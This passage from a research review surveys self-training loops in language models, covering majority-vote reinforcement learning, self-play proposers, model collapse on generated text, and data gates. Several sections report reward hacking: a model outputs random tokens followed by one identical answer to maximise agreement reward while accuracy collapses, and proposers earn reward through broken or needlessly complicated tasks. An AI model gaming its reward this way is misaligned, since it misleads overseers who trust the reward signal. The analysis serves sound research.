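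Real runs looked much like this. Song and colleagues ran the loop on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems, with four Qwen-1.5 models ranging from 7 to 72 billion weights. When the models reasoned about each answer before giving a verdict, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds at every size. It was nearly gone after one round when the 7B model gave its verdict straight away.

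The scores also overstated what the loop had achieved. After one round, the 7B and 14B models gained more accuracy than the gap could explain, because they had learned to put their answers in the format the test required. Comparing only the scores before and after training would have made this gain look like an improvement in mathematics.

Pass@k rose over the rounds when k was small and fell when k was large. Song and colleagues suggest that the models did not recognise that some rare answers were correct, and that training therefore eliminated them.

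Some tasks have almost no gap to begin with. On trivia questions, filtering changed the accuracy of Qwen-2 models by less than one point, presumably because a model that can't produce the right answer can't recognise it either. On small sudoku puzzles, only the largest Qwen-2 model, with 72 billion weights, benefited. Filtering added 17.0 points to its accuracy of 8.8%. Although checking a grid is much easier than filling one in, the smaller models couldn't do it reliably enough to gain anything.

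### Self-improvement reversal

An answer key removes the model's marking errors, but it doesn't make the gains last. In *Progress or Regress?*, Wu, Li and Liu (2024) used correct answers to mark the responses of three models, each with 7 to 8 billion weights, to questions in common sense, mathematics and programming. In each round, the model wrote 50 answers to every question. One version of the training loop fine-tuned the model on its right answers. Another used pairs of right and wrong answers for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make one answer more likely than another. The third alternated between the two methods.

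Pass@1 rose in all three versions, then levelled off or fell slightly after four or five rounds. With the alternating version, Mistral 7B's GSM8K score rose from 61.8% to 72.8%. Wu and colleagues then examined what had changed in Mistral's results.

The researchers gave the first-round model up to 64 attempts at each test problem that it had missed but a later model had solved. It solved nearly all of them. The loop had mostly made the model more likely to give answers it could already reach. The evidence for this is weak on the common-sense questions, because they have five options and 64 guesses will usually include the right one. It is stronger for mathematics and programming, where guessing rarely works.

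Meanwhile, the answers became less varied in wording, meaning and the equations they used. When Wu and colleagues trained Mistral on GSM8K and tested it on harder, unfamiliar algebra problems, fine-tuning and the alternating version both lowered accuracy. DPO raised it, but mainly on the easy problems. They call this pattern, in which pass@1 goes up while other abilities go down, "self-improvement reversal".

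They slightly overstate the DPO result when they describe it as improvement at the expense of harder problems. Their measure is the difference in accuracy between the easiest and hardest levels, divided by accuracy on the easiest. If a model improved from 60% to 72% on the easiest level and stayed at 20% on the hardest, this measure would get worse even though accuracy hadn't fallen on either level.

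### Rewarding agreement

A self-training loop can end much more abruptly without an answer key. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement learning on its own majority votes. The model wrote 32 answers to each problem, and each answer received a reward of 1 if it matched the most common answer and 0 otherwise. They tested the model on competition problems it hadn't trained on.

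Self-training did about as well as training with the correct answers on two of the three training sets. The third, DAPO, is harder and has 17,398 problems. On DAPO, the score at first rose as fast as it did with correct answers, but it peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while the score with correct answers kept rising slowly. Each step used 16 problems, so the peak came after roughly 6,400 to 9,600 problems, before the model had gone through the set once.

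After the collapse, the model answered every question with a string of nearly random tokens followed by the same final answer. This maximizes the reward because 32 identical answers always agree. The reward therefore rose sharply just as accuracy fell, and someone watching only the reward would have thought training was going very well. The KL divergence from the starting model jumped at the same moment, and it could have served as a warning because it can be measured without knowing the correct answers.

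Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to avoid the collapse:

- Stopping early worked well, because the peak came at nearly the same step on every test set. Correct answers for 1% of DAPO, or about 170 problems, were enough to find it.
- Taking the majority votes once, from the starting model, kept training stable. The scores were about as good as with votes that changed during training, so updating the labels had added risk for little benefit.
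- Training on the easiest third of DAPO let the model go through its problems three times without collapsing. That comes to about 17,400 problems, well past the point where the full set had failed.

Easier problems may only delay the collapse. On the MATH training set, which is easier than DAPO, the model also collapsed if training ran for more than two passes.

The same reward did little damage when the model trained on only the 30 problems of a single competition. The model settled on one answer to each problem, and once its answers to each problem agreed, it had almost nothing left to learn from. The collapse on DAPO seems to require a steady supply of new problems, which makes it easier to learn the same answer to every problem than a separate answer to each.

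### Better checks

*Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) compares several checks in the same loop. The model trained on GSM8K for five rounds and was tested after each round on MATH-500, a set of 500 harder problems. The table shows its accuracy in per cent.

| Solutions used for training | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
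| All of them | 45.5 | 46.8 | 46.0 | 44.2 | 42.8 | 41.4 |
| Right final answer | 45.5 | 46.4 | 47.2 | 47.0 | 46.6 | 46.2 |
| Majority answer | 45.5 | 48.6 | 49.0 | 48.8 | 48.4 | 48.0 |
| Right answer and sound steps | 45.5 | 47.2 | 48.6 | 49.8 | 50.6 | 51.2 |

Without a check, the model ended up worse than it started. Checking the final answer prevented this, but the model still didn't improve in every round. The run in the last row also included checks on the arithmetic, the logic and whether the solution respected the conditions of the problem. At first, these extra checks rejected about a third of the solutions that had the right answer. Of these four runs, only this one improved the model in every round, though the gain per round shrank from 1.7 points to 0.6.

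One point on this test equals five problems, so the small declines in the middle rows could be noise. It's odd that majority voting beat the answer key, which has no mistakes. Perhaps the vote also removed solutions that reached the right answer by luck, since a lucky answer is usually in the minority.

When a solution is a program, the whole solution can be checked exactly. In *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, Strozzi (2026) used short programs that transform text, such as by turning full names into initials. The model, a version of Qwen3-4B, was given two examples of input and output and had to write a program that also worked on hidden examples. In each of two rounds, it trained on the programs that passed. Strozzi measured performance with pass@8.

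Averaged over four separate training runs, the score on easy tasks rose by 7.2 points in the first round and 1.9 in the second. On harder tasks, it rose by 5.1 and then 2.8. When Strozzi compared the four runs on the same test split, none showed the gain on harder tasks growing between rounds, although a closer look at one run had shown it growing from 3.2 to 3.9. Two rounds are too few to establish whether the gains would have stopped.

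With more attempts, the starting model overtook the trained one:

| Tasks | Attempts | Starting model | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 | 46.0% | 53.0% |
| Easy | 64 | 68.0% | 61.5% |
| Hard | 8 | 38.0% | 46.0% |
| Hard | 64 | 57.5% | 52.5% |

The table shows one run, but the starting model outperformed the trained model at 64 attempts in all four runs. Strozzi calls this amplification. Some correct programs that the starting model rarely wrote became more common through the loop, while other correct programs became harder to find. Compounding would have meant that gains accelerated or that the trained model solved more than the starting model could with many attempts.

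The average number of different correct programs per solved task in the training data rose from 2.79 to 4.05, even as the model became less able to solve tasks with 64 attempts. A developer who measured only the variety of the training set would have missed this decline.

### Six methods over 15 rounds

*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed comparison of long runs. It compares six methods over 15 rounds, each starting from Qwen3-4B-Base. Two of the methods are new to this report. SPIN trains a model to prefer reference responses to its own, and R-Diverse is a version of R-Zero with stronger measures against repetitive questions. In the "bare loop", the model writes questions and answers and trains on them with no special selection or reward.

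| Method | Best accuracy (round) | Accuracy at round 15 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare loop | 42.99 (4) | 28.93 | 14.1 |
| STaR | 45.43 (9) | 36.37 | 9.1 |
| SPIN | 47.55 (7) | 37.41 | 10.1 |
| Absolute Zero | 48.27 (9) | 41.58 | 6.7 |
| R-Zero | 48.74 (9) | 44.32 | 4.4 |
| R-Diverse | 49.91 (8) | 45.47 | 4.4 |

Every method's performance rose and then fell. Wang and colleagues' later tables call the run with the steepest fall "Vanilla" and list R-Zero separately, with a much smaller fall. The steepest fall is easy to misattribute to R-Zero because they use that name for the Vanilla run when they first describe it.

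R-Zero's result is surprising because R-Zero relies on majority votes, while STaR and Absolute Zero normally have a verifier. But Wang and colleagues ran the existing methods with their own system's majority-vote verifier, so STaR may not have had its answer key. We therefore can't tell from this comparison whether a verifier slows the decline.

They examined the bare loop most closely, by sampling eight solutions to each of 500 test problems:

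| Round | Pass@1 | Pass@8 | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 41.58 | 73.8 | 2.70 |
| 3 | 42.30 | 74.6 | 2.74 |
| 4 | 42.99 | 75.4 | 2.64 |
| 8 | 38.28 | 68.6 | 2.09 |
| 15 | 28.93 | 55.6 | 1.41 |

The text dates the start of the decline to round 9, but by round 8 accuracy was already 4.7 points below its peak.

Some of the fall in the last column is automatic, because a model with fewer correct solutions has fewer different ones. Looking only at problems the model solved at least once roughly corrects for this. At round 4, these problems had an average of about 4.6 correct solutions out of eight, of which 3.5 were different. At round 15, they had about 4.2, of which 2.5 were different. The number of correct solutions fell only slightly, so most of the lost variety on these problems came from the correct solutions becoming more alike.

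Narrowing alone doesn't explain why pass@1 fell. In the studies by Wu and colleagues and Strozzi, the model became less varied but more accurate on the first attempt. The bare loop lost both variety and first-attempt accuracy, even though it checked answers against an answer key. Wang and colleagues argue that late rounds train the model on answers it already gives with high probability, which pushes out less likely but correct ones. That accounts for the fall in pass@8 but not for why the remaining answers were wrong more often, and they ran no experiment to find out.

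The absolute scores are also puzzling. In the paper's main comparison, the untrained Qwen3-4B-Base scores 67.96 on MATH-500 and R-Zero scores 79.37. The paper also labels the scores in the 15-round runs as accuracy on MATH, but they are all far lower. Stricter marking or different test problems might account for the gap, but the paper doesn't explain it, so the changes within each run are more informative than the absolute scores.

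Scores also rose and then fell in two other tests of the bare loop. Llama-3.1-8B reached 45.16 on mathematics at round 5 and ended at 37.84. On a programming test, Qwen3-4B reached 59.10 at round 6 and ended at 51.70.

### Measuring what a round adds

Wang and colleagues wanted a warning sign that appears before accuracy falls and can be detected without knowing the correct answers. Four common measures fluctuated during the bare loop without signalling the decline: reward variance, the model's entropy and two measures of repeated wording.

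Their own measure, learnable information gain, asks how much of a round's data is new compared with the round before. The calculation uses a separate small model, Pythia-160M:

1. Fine-tune a fresh copy of Pythia on the questions and answers from round t − 1.
2. Compute its average loss on that same data.
3. Compute its average loss on the data from round t.
4. Subtract the first loss from the second.

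The result is the gain, Cₜ. If Pythia's loss is 1.2 on the old data and 1.5 on the new, Cₜ is 0.3, so the new data contain patterns that the old data don't. If both losses are 1.2, Cₜ is zero. In the bare loop, Cₜ reached zero at round 3, one round before accuracy peaked. For all six methods, it fell below a tenth of its first value one to four rounds before the peak.

If Pythia fitted the old data perfectly, the gain would be

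Cₜ = KL(pₜ ‖ pₜ₋₁) + H(pₜ) − H(pₜ₋₁)

where pₜ is the distribution of the data in round t and H is its entropy. The first term measures how far the data have moved, and the rest measures whether they have become more or less varied.

The KL divergence and the change in entropy can cancel out. Suppose half the solutions in one round use the quadratic formula and half use factorising, and in the next round they all use the formula. The KL divergence is log 2 and the entropy falls by log 2, so the gain is zero, just as it would be if nothing had changed. A low gain means that the round added nothing new, but we can't tell from it whether the solutions stayed the same or became less varied.

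The opposite mistake is also possible, because nonsense counts as new. When Shafayat and colleagues' model began writing random tokens, the gain would probably have risen sharply, just when training should have stopped. Wang and colleagues didn't observe such a collapse, and they note that they haven't tested the measure with a reward that a model could learn to exploit.

They also prove a limit on closed loops. Let P be the model's weights and X the skill it is meant to learn. The new weights depend only on the old weights and on random choices, so they can't contain more information about X:

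I(Pₜ₊₁; X) ≤ I(Pₜ; X)

where I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. This doesn't rule out improvement. A model's weights can contain a method that it seldom uses, and self-training can make it use that method more often. The limit also disappears once anything from outside enters, including an answer key. It therefore doesn't cover the bare loop, which used one and still declined more than any other method.

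### When to stop

Wang and colleagues stop the loop once Cₜ has stayed below a tenth of C₁ for two rounds in a row. Across the six methods, this rule gave an average accuracy of 46.32, compared with 39.01 for running all 15 rounds. Using the test answers to pick the best round of each run would have given 47.15.

The usual way to decide when to stop is to set aside some labelled problems and end training when accuracy on them hasn't improved for two rounds. This gave 47.01, slightly better than the information-gain rule. The information-gain rule makes sense mainly when no labelled problems are available, and the results from Shafayat and colleagues suggest that fewer than 200 may be enough. The rule also needs care if the task changes. When the loop switched from mathematics to programming while Pythia was still fitted to the mathematics, the warning came two rounds after the peak.

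ATRI, the full system, uses the same measure within each round to give extra weight to questions and answers on which Pythia's loss is above the previous round's average, and it ignores the rest. The following table shows each part's separate effect on the average score across seven mathematics tests.

| | No weighting | Weighting |
|---|---|---|
| No stopping rule | 50.18 | 51.27 |
| Stopping rule | 52.49 | 53.55 |

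The stopping rule adds about 2.3 points and the weighting about 1.1, and each adds nearly the same amount with or without the other. The gain from stopping depends on how long the loop would otherwise have run. Scores varied little with the threshold, staying between 52.46 and 53.55 for thresholds from 5% to 30% of C₁.

After the loop had stopped, adding outside questions raised the score further, to 55.67. The model still wrote the solutions, but the questions came from public mathematics collections. The program chose questions that differed from the latest training data and resembled those the model had been getting wrong. This supports Song and colleagues' view that loops stall for lack of new information, at least when the new information is well chosen.

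### What pass@k leaves out

Much of the evidence for narrowing rests on pass@k, which measures only part of it. Rath, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, point out that for a single problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

where p is the chance that one attempt is right. Nothing else enters the formula. If one model solves a problem half the time by a single method and another solves it half the time by five different methods, they have the same pass@k for every k.

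They showed that this matters in practice by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K with reinforcement learning and, separately, by fine-tuning it on the shortest correct solution it had written to each problem. With 32 attempts per problem (pass@32), the resulting models scored almost the same, at 96.9% and 97.2%. But these scores did not reflect that the correct solutions from reinforcement learning were about 15% less varied, as measured by the share of three-word sequences that were distinct.

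These were single training runs, so they don't show how the variety of answers would change over many rounds. The fine-tuned models gave more varied answers than they had before fine-tuning, which is evidence that training a model on its own answers doesn't always narrow their range. Part of the increase came from more wrong answers.

Rath and colleagues also compared both models with the starting model. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, the starting model scored higher than either at every k, although its lead over reinforcement learning was small enough to be chance. Reinforcement learning beat fine-tuning at pass@1 only because its score had dropped less. Wang and colleagues' detailed figures for the bare loop start at round 2, so they don't show whether even its best round was better than no self-training.

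### Gains that lasted longer

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) kept a self-training loop improving for 200 rounds. Their model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, writes proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The goal was to prove as many as possible of a fixed set of 3,323 theorems. For each theorem still unproved, a proposer wrote a simpler, related one for the solver to practise on.

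They argue that earlier self-play loops stalled because the proposer's reward depended only on difficulty. It could earn that reward by writing needlessly complicated problems that taught the solver nothing useful. They therefore added a third role, the Guide, which scores each practice problem for relevance and clarity. All three roles start from the same model, but the Guide doesn't change during the loop. The proposer's reward is

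(1 − s) × Guide's score

where s is the share of the solver's eight attempts that succeed. The reward is zero if no attempt succeeds or if the problem is among the easiest 30% in the round.

Without the Guide, the share of practice problems whose conclusion was a list of alternatives ("A or B or C") rose above 80%, but with the Guide it stayed close to the share in the original theorems. Keeping the proposer fixed also avoided this degeneration, but the solver soon learned all it could from that proposer's problems.

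The solver's training method also mattered. A standard form of reinforcement learning caused entropy collapse, which left the proposer with little to learn from, because the proposer earns no reward for problems that the solver always or never solves. Bailey and colleagues instead trained the solver on correct proofs of problems it solved no more than half the time.

In fewer than 80 rounds, the loop passed the estimated limit of ordinary reinforcement learning on the same theorems. Its own eventual limit was estimated to be about 7% higher. By the end, the 7B model had proved more of the theorems than a related 671B model could in four attempts each.

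That last comparison is less impressive than it sounds. Over 200 rounds, the small model made about 1,600 attempts at each theorem. The count also included every theorem it had ever proved, so it could never fall, and a model that forgot old proofs while finding new ones would still have appeared to improve. Pass@8, which can fall, also rose steadily, and that is better evidence of progress. But it too was measured on the training theorems, so the rise shows that the loop got better at a fixed list of problems, as intended, though not necessarily at mathematics in general.

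Checking proofs with Lean isn't enough by itself to keep a self-training loop improving. *ImProver 2* (2026) trained a model on its own rewrites of Lean proofs to make proofs shorter or better organised. Most of the improvement came in the first two or three rounds, then scores levelled off or fell. The paper attributes this to the model having already learned the most common and useful ways to rewrite a proof. The loop had no proposer to write new problems aimed at what the model couldn't yet do.

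ProRL, by Liu and colleagues, also produced lasting gains, and Strozzi describes it as the clearest evidence against the amplification account. ProRL ran reinforcement learning for thousands of steps on a wide range of tasks with automatic checks, periodically resetting the reference model used in the KL penalty. Pass@k rose for both small and large k, and the trained model solved some problems that the starting model never solved. Strozzi questions how much these newly solved problems prove, because in the text-transformation tasks, success rates that appeared to be zero turned out to come from testing too few examples.

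Nearly all the models in these long runs had 8 billion weights or fewer. Song and colleagues tested models of up to 72 billion and found that the gains ran out at a similar rate, so size alone may not help. The tasks were mostly mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. The longest of these runs on open-ended writing is still the three rounds of Self-Rewarding.

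## Experiments that change one part of the loop

The long runs show that self-training often stops helping, but they don't show which part of the loop causes this. Researchers have looked for the cause by separately changing the treatment of old training data, the number of models, the filter on new examples or the training algorithm.

### Retraining on generated text

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens, and trained the next model on these continuations. They repeated this for nine generations and ran the whole experiment five times.

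They measured perplexity on real Wikipedia text, where lower is better. OPT-125m scored 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after fine-tuning on the real articles. The paper reports the later damage as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". This probably means a rise from 20 to 28, not a rise of 20 to 28 points, although 20 doesn't match the 34 reported for the first model. Either way, the later models did much better than OPT-125m did before fine-tuning.

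The text itself got much worse. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model wrote about church architecture. The fifth-generation model wrote a long list of languages, and the ninth wrote about jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails. Both kinds of drift occurred. The output narrowed, as more and more of it was text to which the first model assigned high probability. It also became corrupted, as a growing share was text that the first model would never have produced.

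In a second version, the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original articles at every generation, and performance fell only slightly. These runs also trained for ten passes instead of five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the original articles, although it is often taken as proof that a little real data prevents collapse.

The prompts were real Wikipedia text at every generation, which kept the loop from closing completely. But Shumailov and colleagues generated the continuations with beam search, which tracks the few most probable continuations and outputs the best one, so unusual wording disappeared before training began. Beam search also tends to produce repetition, but that wasn't the whole problem. When the team penalised repeated phrases, perplexity doubled.

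### Keeping the old data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues tested what happens when the old data stay in the training set. They trained each small model from scratch, starting with TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, as the training set. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote these stories, so "real" data here only means data from outside the loop. After each round, the latest model wrote a new collection the same size as TinyStories. In one version of the experiment, this collection replaced the previous training set, and in the other it was added to it.

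The table gives the loss on held-out stories. "Cautious sampling" means a temperature of 0.3 instead of 1.0, which makes the model pick its most likely words more often.

| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, data added | Round 4, data replaced | Round 10, data replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9M weights | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| Same, cautious sampling | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Llama 2, 42M weights | 1.90 | 1.76 | 2.52 | not run |
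| Llama 2, 126M weights | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | not run |

A rise in loss from 1.82 to 2.91 takes perplexity from about 6 to 18. With cautious sampling, perplexity reaches about 19,000. How a loop samples its text can therefore matter more than the number of rounds, at least when the loop discards the old data.

Adding data also makes the training set larger, which could explain the result by itself. To check, the researchers ran a third version in which the training set contained only the newest model's stories, but enough of them to match the size of the growing pool. In this version, the 9M model's loss at round 4 was 2.18. So size accounts for about a third of the difference between replacing and adding, and keeping the old stories accounts for the rest.

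By round 4 the model was training on four times as much text, so the fall from 1.82 to 1.74 doesn't show that it learned anything from the generated stories. A side experiment suggests that repeating the original data would have worked better. On a fifth of TinyStories, the loss was 2.56 after one pass. Adding three rounds of generated stories lowered it to 2.28, but three passes through the original fifth alone gave 1.99.

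Keeping the data didn't prevent all narrowing either. An image generator trained on faces came to draw essentially one face when its data were replaced. When the data were kept, it drew varied faces but mostly stopped drawing glasses and accessories. It could still reconstruct glasses in a photograph, so it hadn't lost the ability to represent them.

### The regression bound

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also proved a version of this result for linear regression. Their setting has more examples than features, and the damage comes from fresh noise in every round's labels. In the regression in *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts*, by contrast, there were fewer examples than features and the models gradually lost the signal.

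Let d be the number of features, T the number of examples per round and σ² the variance of the noise. The first model's error is

E = σ²d / (T − d − 1)

After n rounds, the error depends on what happens to the old data:

- Replaced: E × n
- Replaced by a synthetic set that grows each round: E × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)
- Kept: E × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

When the old data stay in the pool, the labels from round i make up 1/i of it when they are added. Their noise therefore shifts the fitted weights by 1/i as much and adds 1/i² as much squared error. The 1/i² terms never sum to more than π²/6, or about 1.64, however many rounds are run.

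| Rounds | Replaced | Replaced, growing set | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 E | 2.9 E | 1.55 E |
| 100 | 100 E | 5.2 E | 1.63 E |
| 1,000 | 1,000 E | 7.5 E | 1.64 E |

A loop that keeps its data can run forever without its error growing much, but the error never falls below its level in round 1.

### Which case resembles practice

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that experiments that replace all the data say little about the future of AI, because nobody deletes the internet after training a model. Synthetic text piles up next to human text, and developers filter both. (Schaeffer was also one of the lead researchers on the TinyStories experiments, so this isn't an outside assessment of them.)

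They also found eight definitions of "model collapse" in 28 papers. They say the Wikipedia experiment showed no collapse under the definition that requires error to grow without limit, because perplexity levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. In another case, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then stopped rising, and two teams looking at the same chart disagreed about whether the model had collapsed.

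*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2024) proves, again for regression, that if as little as 1% of the training data is synthetic, larger and larger training sets can stop improving the model. Larger models can make the effect worse. This result is compatible with the earlier ones, though it seems to contradict them, because a model's error can stay bounded even when more data no longer reduces it. Which result matters depends on whether a developer wants to keep the model from getting worse or expects it to keep improving.

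The guarantee that keeping old data prevents collapse also has conditions. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that maximum-likelihood training on an accumulating pool avoids collapse under standard assumptions, even as the share of real data goes to zero. It also constructs cases where those assumptions fail and collapse happens arbitrarily fast. These cases are artificial, but they show that keeping old data is not always enough.

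A middle case keeps all the data in the pool but trains each model on a sample of fixed size. Schaeffer and colleagues report that the error appears to stabilise in this case, though nobody had proved it when they wrote.

The argument about the internet applies to pretraining, not to self-evolving fine-tuning sets. STaR, Self-Rewarding and R-Zero all replace the previous round's data, which that argument treats as unrealistic. They also filter what they generate, which neither the Wikipedia nor the TinyStories loop did, so the loss figures above don't predict how fast their models would decline. Keeping old data is easy in such a loop and seems worth trying, but it may help less than it did in the TinyStories runs. The oldest data there were the cleanest, whereas a loop that starts from a weak model may produce its worst examples first.

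Even Schaeffer and colleagues expect rare kinds of real data to be lost, and they say it's unclear how many and how quickly.

### Which grammar goes first

Liu (2026), in *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language*, studied which features of writing disappear when a model trains on its own text. Liu tested five models with 124 million to 2.8 billion weights. In each of ten rounds, each model wrote 3,000 texts of 256 tokens and then trained on them for one pass, with no human text mixed in. Liu counted 17 features of the writing and, before seeing any results, gave each a "structural depth" from 0 to 3, which is the number of nested grammatical relations the feature needs. "However" can go almost anywhere in a sentence, so its depth is 0. A passive needs an auxiliary verb and a rearranged sentence, so its depth is 2.

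These are some of the changes for GPT-2, the smallest of the five models:

| Feature | Depth | Change in frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Discourse markers ("however", "moreover") | 0 | +126% |
| Hedges ("perhaps", "somewhat") | 0 | +44% |
| Exclamation marks | 0 | −99% |
| Regular past tense | 1 | +80% |
| Question marks | 2 | −92% |
| Passives | 2 | −56% |
| Irregular past tense | 2 | −52% |
| Adverbial clauses | 2 | +2% |
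| Subjunctives | 3 | −53% |

Across all five models, depth (rank correlation 0.54) was a better predictor of decline than rarity (0.23), whereas the usual account of model collapse predicts that rare features disappear first. When Liu fine-tuned on human text instead, the correlation with depth was only 0.04, which is good evidence that self-training, rather than fine-tuning in general, caused the pattern.

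The theory is less convincing than the counts. "Went" requires no more grammar than "walked", and Liu puts irregular verbs at depth 2 only because they tended to appear in embedded clauses, though the overall correlation remains significant if they are moved to depth 1. For GPT-2 alone, the correlation with depth could be due to chance. In Pythia-1.4B, question marks became 44% more common and parentheses 723% more common. In the largest model, features at depths 2 and 3 barely changed on average, while those at depth 0 more than quadrupled. The paper's subtitle, "Deep syntax dies", describes GPT-2 better than the bigger models. The growth of stock connectives is the more consistent finding.

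But a developer who watched only common measures of complexity would have thought GPT-2's writing was getting more sophisticated. On average, words got longer, vocabulary became more varied, and the trees that represent sentence structure got 45% deeper. Liu attributes this to long chains of loosely joined phrases.

### Several models instead of one

A model might avoid some of this loss by also learning from text that other models wrote. Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, used nearly the same Wikipedia set-up as the 2024 experiment, with beam search and real prompts. They split the training data evenly among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a model. After each round, they pooled all the generated text, shuffled it and split it among the copies again. The total amount of data stayed the same throughout.

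A single model did best at first because it had all the real data. Its lead lasted three rounds with OPT-125m and two with GPT-2. Averaged over ten rounds, a group of four models had the lowest perplexity. A group of sixteen started badly because each model had only a sixteenth of the data, but it improved over the rounds while the single model quickly got worse. When Hodel and West used a model nearly three times as large, the single model declined faster, and the best number of models over ten rounds rose from four to sixteen.

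Replacing 10% of the generated text with real text in every round helped the single model most and narrowed the gap, but several models still performed better.

However, splitting the data means that each model not only sees text from other models but also trains on less text per round. If the generated text is harmful, training on less of it would reduce the harm even if variety had no benefit. Hodel and West accept that this explains part of the effect, but report that in follow-up tests they couldn't attribute all of it to the amount of data or to overfitting. The models were also tiny and differed only in which random slice of Wikipedia they had seen, so it is unknown how far the result applies to large models trained by different companies.

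### Data gates

Self-play loops such as Absolute Zero also have a data gate, which controls which of the proposer's tasks enter the training set. When such loops fail, researchers usually try to fix the reward. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) varied the gate and the reward separately in *Survive or Collapse*.

As in Absolute Zero, one model (here Qwen3-4B-Base) plays both roles, but the solver's only task is to predict a Python program's output. The gate runs each program twice and admits it only if it finishes and gives the same output both times. With the gate off, anything in the right format gets in.

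The solver's reward takes one of two forms. In the first, an answer gets 1 if it matches Python's output and 0 otherwise. In the second, the solver answers each question 16 times, and each answer's reward is the fraction of the 16 that agree with it, with no check that it's correct. The proposer's reward is the fraction of the solver's attempts that fail, judged against either Python's output or the output the proposer supplied.

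Training uses group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same question and scores each against the rest:

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / (group's standard deviation)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. If all the answers to a question earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that question.

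The table shows accuracy on held-out problems for all seven combinations that Pu and colleagues ran. The last column is for a second, simpler task.

| Proposer judged by | Solver judged by | Gate | Python task | Integer task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | | | 0.14 | 0.53 |
| True outputs | True outputs | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| True outputs | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Its own claims | Agreement | On | 0.67 | 0.60 |
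| True outputs | True outputs | Off | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Its own claims | True outputs | Off | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| True outputs | Agreement | Off | 0.002 | 0.38 |
| Its own claims | Agreement | Off | 0.007 | 0.18 |

On the Python task, a solver that never saw a correct answer did almost as well as one that did, as long as the gate was in place. Every version without the gate ended far below where it had started. The researchers found the same pattern when they tested the models on predicting inputs and on writing code.

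#### Why bad tasks earn more

Bad tasks can do harm because the agreement reward can be higher for them than for good tasks. Suppose a program has a clear output, and the solver gets it right in ten of 16 attempts and makes six different mistakes. Each right answer earns 10/16 and each mistake earns 1/16, for an average of 0.41. Now suppose another program crashes, and the solver has learned to answer "None" whenever it can't determine the output. All 16 answers agree, so the average reward is 1.

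On a good task, agreement favors the right answer because separate attempts that reason correctly all reach it. A broken task has no right answer, so attempts can agree only through a shared habit. GRPO strengthens that habit, which can then spread to good tasks. Once all 16 answers agree on every task, every advantage is zero and GRPO provides no signal to correct the model. Without the gate, the difference between the solver's reward and its true accuracy reached about 1.0, the largest possible value, within roughly 200 training steps.

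Judging the solver by true outputs didn't help on the Python task, for a different reason. Some Python programs have no single true output. For example, a program that prints a set of words can change their order between runs, so a solver can reason perfectly and still get zero. As such programs filled the training set, the reward became noise.

#### The simpler task

To test that explanation, Pu and colleagues built a small language with 15 operators, such as ADD, MAX and "if-then-else". Every valid expression in it gives exactly one integer, so tasks can't be ambiguous. As expected, solvers judged by true outputs no longer collapsed when the gate was off, and stayed near the starting score of 0.53. Solvers judged by agreement still got worse, since a model can repeatedly give the same wrong integer just as easily as the same wrong string.

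The gains on this task are small, though. The test had 150 problems, so a score near 0.6 has a standard error of about four points. The rise from 0.53 to around 0.61 could be due to chance in any one run, but the fall to 0.18 is too large for that.

The same column casts doubt on another of the paper's claims. On the Python task, with no gate and a solver judged by agreement, the model collapsed sooner when the proposer was judged by true outputs. The paper calls this the "Grounded Proposer Paradox" and suggests that clean, well-structured tasks make it easiest for the solver to agree with itself. On the integer task, however, the run with the proposer judged by true outputs ended at 0.38, while the other ended at 0.18. The paper reports no repeated runs, so the paradox may just be chance variation between two runs.

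#### Is a gate enough?

Pu and colleagues conclude that a strict gate is enough for stability and that none of the rewards they tested is enough without one, but both claims need qualifying.

Their proposer gets the highest reward for tasks that the solver always fails, which gives it an incentive to write broken programs. Absolute Zero removes this incentive by giving no reward for tasks that are never solved. None of the seven runs used such a rule, so they don't show whether a better proposer reward could partly replace the gate.

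Checking that problems are valid may not be enough to prevent collapse. The DAPO problems in Shafayat and colleagues' majority-vote experiment would pass any validity check, but the model still collapsed after peaking at 6,400 to 9,600 problems. The gated runs here lasted at most 700 steps with eight solver questions each, or 5,600 questions. The models and tasks differ, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but the gated runs may have ended too early to fail.

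### A leaky gate

Real filters make mistakes, so Pu and colleagues also let a fraction of the failed programs through. They did this in the version in which neither reward used true outputs.

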